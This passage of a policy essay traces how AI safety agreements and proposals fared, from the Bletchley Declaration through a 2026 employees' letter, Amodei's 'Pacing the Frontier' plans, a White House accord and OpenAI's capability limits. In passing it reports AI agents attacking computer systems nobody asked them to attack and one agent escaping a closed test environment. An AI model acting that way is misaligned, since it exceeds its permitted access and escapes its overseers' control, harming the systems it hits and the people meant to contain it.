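| Network of institutes | No public plan | Planned in Seoul; first met in San Francisco in November 2024 | Dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | Sunak proposed an expert panel | Interim edition in May 2024, full edition in January 2025 | Second edition in February 2026 |
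| Summit series | One planned summit | South Korea and France agreed to host the next two | Moved from severe risks to access and growth |

The declaration more plausibly contributed to the results lower in the table. At Bletchley, governments resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". A year later, nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of the network of institutes. China was not among them, so the group was less inclusive than governments had promised at Bletchley. It looks more like the small, committed group that Downs and his colleagues recommended, formed out of a broad one.

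The International AI Safety Report is the strongest example of a vague agreement leading to action. Sunak had proposed the idea before the summit, but Britain needed other governments to nominate experts and accept the result, and 30 countries did, including China. The report supplies the shared facts that a framework convention is meant to produce. Negotiators have had little chance to use them, though, because no government has opened talks on binding global rules for frontier AI.

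The summits went ahead, but the governments at Bletchley had arranged only the next one and had not set its subject. Each later host chose its own agenda, and by the New Delhi summit the declaration no longer mentioned risk. The Vienna delegates had also agreed to keep meeting, but they specified what the meetings should produce.

The institutes changed in a similar way. When Britain renamed its institute, the government said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on crime and national security. The American institute, which the Biden administration had set up to make AI safer, kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but the Trump administration also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The Bletchley text didn't specify what such an institute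 should do, so it gave other governments no grounds for complaint.

There is little evidence that the Bletchley Declaration blocked further action. Sunak had already refused to "rush to regulate" before the summit, so he didn't need the declaration as an excuse. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Its ministers did not give the declaration as the reason. The EU endorsed the declaration and reached political agreement on its AI Act a month later. The Act had been in preparation since 2021, so the declaration did not bring it about, but the EU's example shows that governments that wanted binding rules could sign a vague text and still pursue them.

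### After the July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' request for tools to slow AI down, is a useful test case because several of its most powerful signers made more specific proposals within months.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which was released on 28 July. The next day, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement that AI might soon have to slow down but that no company could risk doing so alone.

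The US government had already been restricting some models before the letter, which Fortune (2026) found "notably careful and slightly vague". Fortune reports that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures controlled who could use finished models, but the signers also wanted tools to control how fast companies develop new ones.

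Amodei made the first detailed proposal on 12 September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
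- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Amodei's essay took its title and stated goal from the employees' letter and links to the letter's website, but this is weak evidence that the letter prompted it. Amodei had signed the letter himself, so he presumably already agreed with most of it. He also says he wrote the essay because AI had begun to advance much faster that summer by helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Emily Hallas of the Washington Examiner names a further trigger, the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks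 paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Given these other reasons, Amodei might well have written the essay without the letter.

The letter may have had more effect on the response. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. The head of a company takes a risk by publicly agreeing with a rival who wants everyone to slow down, but the risk is smaller when hundreds of employees have already signed a similar request and the company has endorsed it. John Schulman wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that he had signed because the statement helped to "establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The quick agreement in September is consistent with his reasoning, but it would also be expected if the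 summer's incidents had frightened everyone at once.

Amodei did not think the 2023 pause letter was a useful first step. He wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then", because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about the dangers of later ones. On this view, the letter failed to win over the companies because of its timing, and more careful wording would not have helped.

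### Washington's answer

The employees had addressed their letter to the US government, but President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay. At his golf resort in Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He soon called the risks a "hoax" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He thought the only guardrail the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Congress was in no hurry to act either (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

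Sacks described the alarm behind calls for a slowdown as a political ploy by the largest companies and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

Some critics who wanted more regulation also distrusted the source of the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf complained that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

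That September, the United States took steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei later applauded. A hotline is a small international governance tool, so it fits the employees' request. But it has no visible connection to their letter, and the two governments could have wanted one because of the summer's incidents. It also helps them respond to an accident but gives neither a way to slow development.

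The other result was the White House accord of 29 September, a single page that Trump compared to a constitution. In it, the six companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. They referred only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

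Of the agreements compared here, the accord is the most likely to have blocked action. Sacks, who opposed new rules, cited it as a sign that the companies were already taking responsibility. Basu concluded that it made self-regulation the government's official response to a series of alarming safety failures. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

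However, Trump had rejected regulation two weeks before anyone signed the accord, and Congress was not close to passing a bill that the accord could have displaced. The accord may have helped the administration justify a decision it had already made. If Congress does come close to passing a law and opponents argue that the accord is enough, the case that the accord blocks legislation will be much stronger.

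Repeating a general warning can also lose policymakers' attention if they tire of the people giving it, and this may have started to happen. By late October, lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with the heads of AI companies, whom they had come to see as a political liability (Curi 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*).

### Whether support held as the requests became specific

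On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made public statements within hours of one another, but only Anthropic's statement resembled a draft law.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier in general. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block training or releases. Amodei still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

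He also addressed some legal questions that a short statement can avoid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz agreed with both points but thought even the best practices Anthropic had in mind were "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

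In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signer of the July letter, had suggested a shared measure for such limits a week earlier. The measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. For example, a model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

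A number such as perplexity is easier to compare than a phrase such as "meaningful new capabilities", though companies would have to test their models on the same text and divide it into words in the same way. But OpenAI did not propose a value for the first limit. It wanted the limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

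The table shows scores for all five texts, using the earlier method. The scores for the newer four are rough because two of them are long essays with no one central request.

| Text | Specificity (out of 12) | Strongest elements | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 3 | Actor | More than 1,100 employees; OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Amodei's three steps, September | 5 | Actor, check | Altman; Hassabis and Musk backed the direction |
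| White House accord, September | 5 | Actor, check | Six companies and President Trump |
| Amodei's outline, November | 10 | Actor, action, check, consequence | No other company head reported by 2 December |
| OpenAI's proposal, November | 4 | Actor | No other company head reported by 2 December |

The heads of rival companies backed a single plan in September, but in November each backed something of their own or something more general. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that there was "no path forward without regulation" but did not say which regulation he wanted. Support for doing something had therefore held, and had perhaps widened, but no other company head was reported to support the most specific plan.

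Support changed as the clause argument predicts, but two days is very little time to collect endorsements of a long essay. The two November proposals are also compatible, since Congress could adopt Amodei's audits and OpenAI's capability limits in the same law, and each would fill a gap in the other. The statements came so close together that the companies may have been cooperating more than their separate texts suggest.

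Sacks objected to Amodei's outline as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, while developers of small custom models could not. This objection is easier to answer than his September complaint that the whole alarm was a ploy, because it concerns a specific proposal that both sides could revise. Amodei described his outline as legislation for frontier AI, so Congress could exempt small models by setting a threshold. VandeHei and Allen note a difficulty with such an exemption, since safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

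The vaguer versions had done no better with the government. Trump dismissed the September call even though it contained no draft law, and he accepted a text only when the companies agreed to police themselves. He objected to slowing down at all, so leaving out the details could not remove his objection. The July letter was vague enough for a thousand employees with different views to sign, but the US government was the one party that had to act on it.

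The companies themselves slowed down a little. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The escape explains the pause better than the letter does. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, which Amodei announced alongside his November outline. He presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards following the rules he wanted Congress to pass. Schulman had hoped in July that companies would begin before the government did. However, neither company had persuaded the other to wait.
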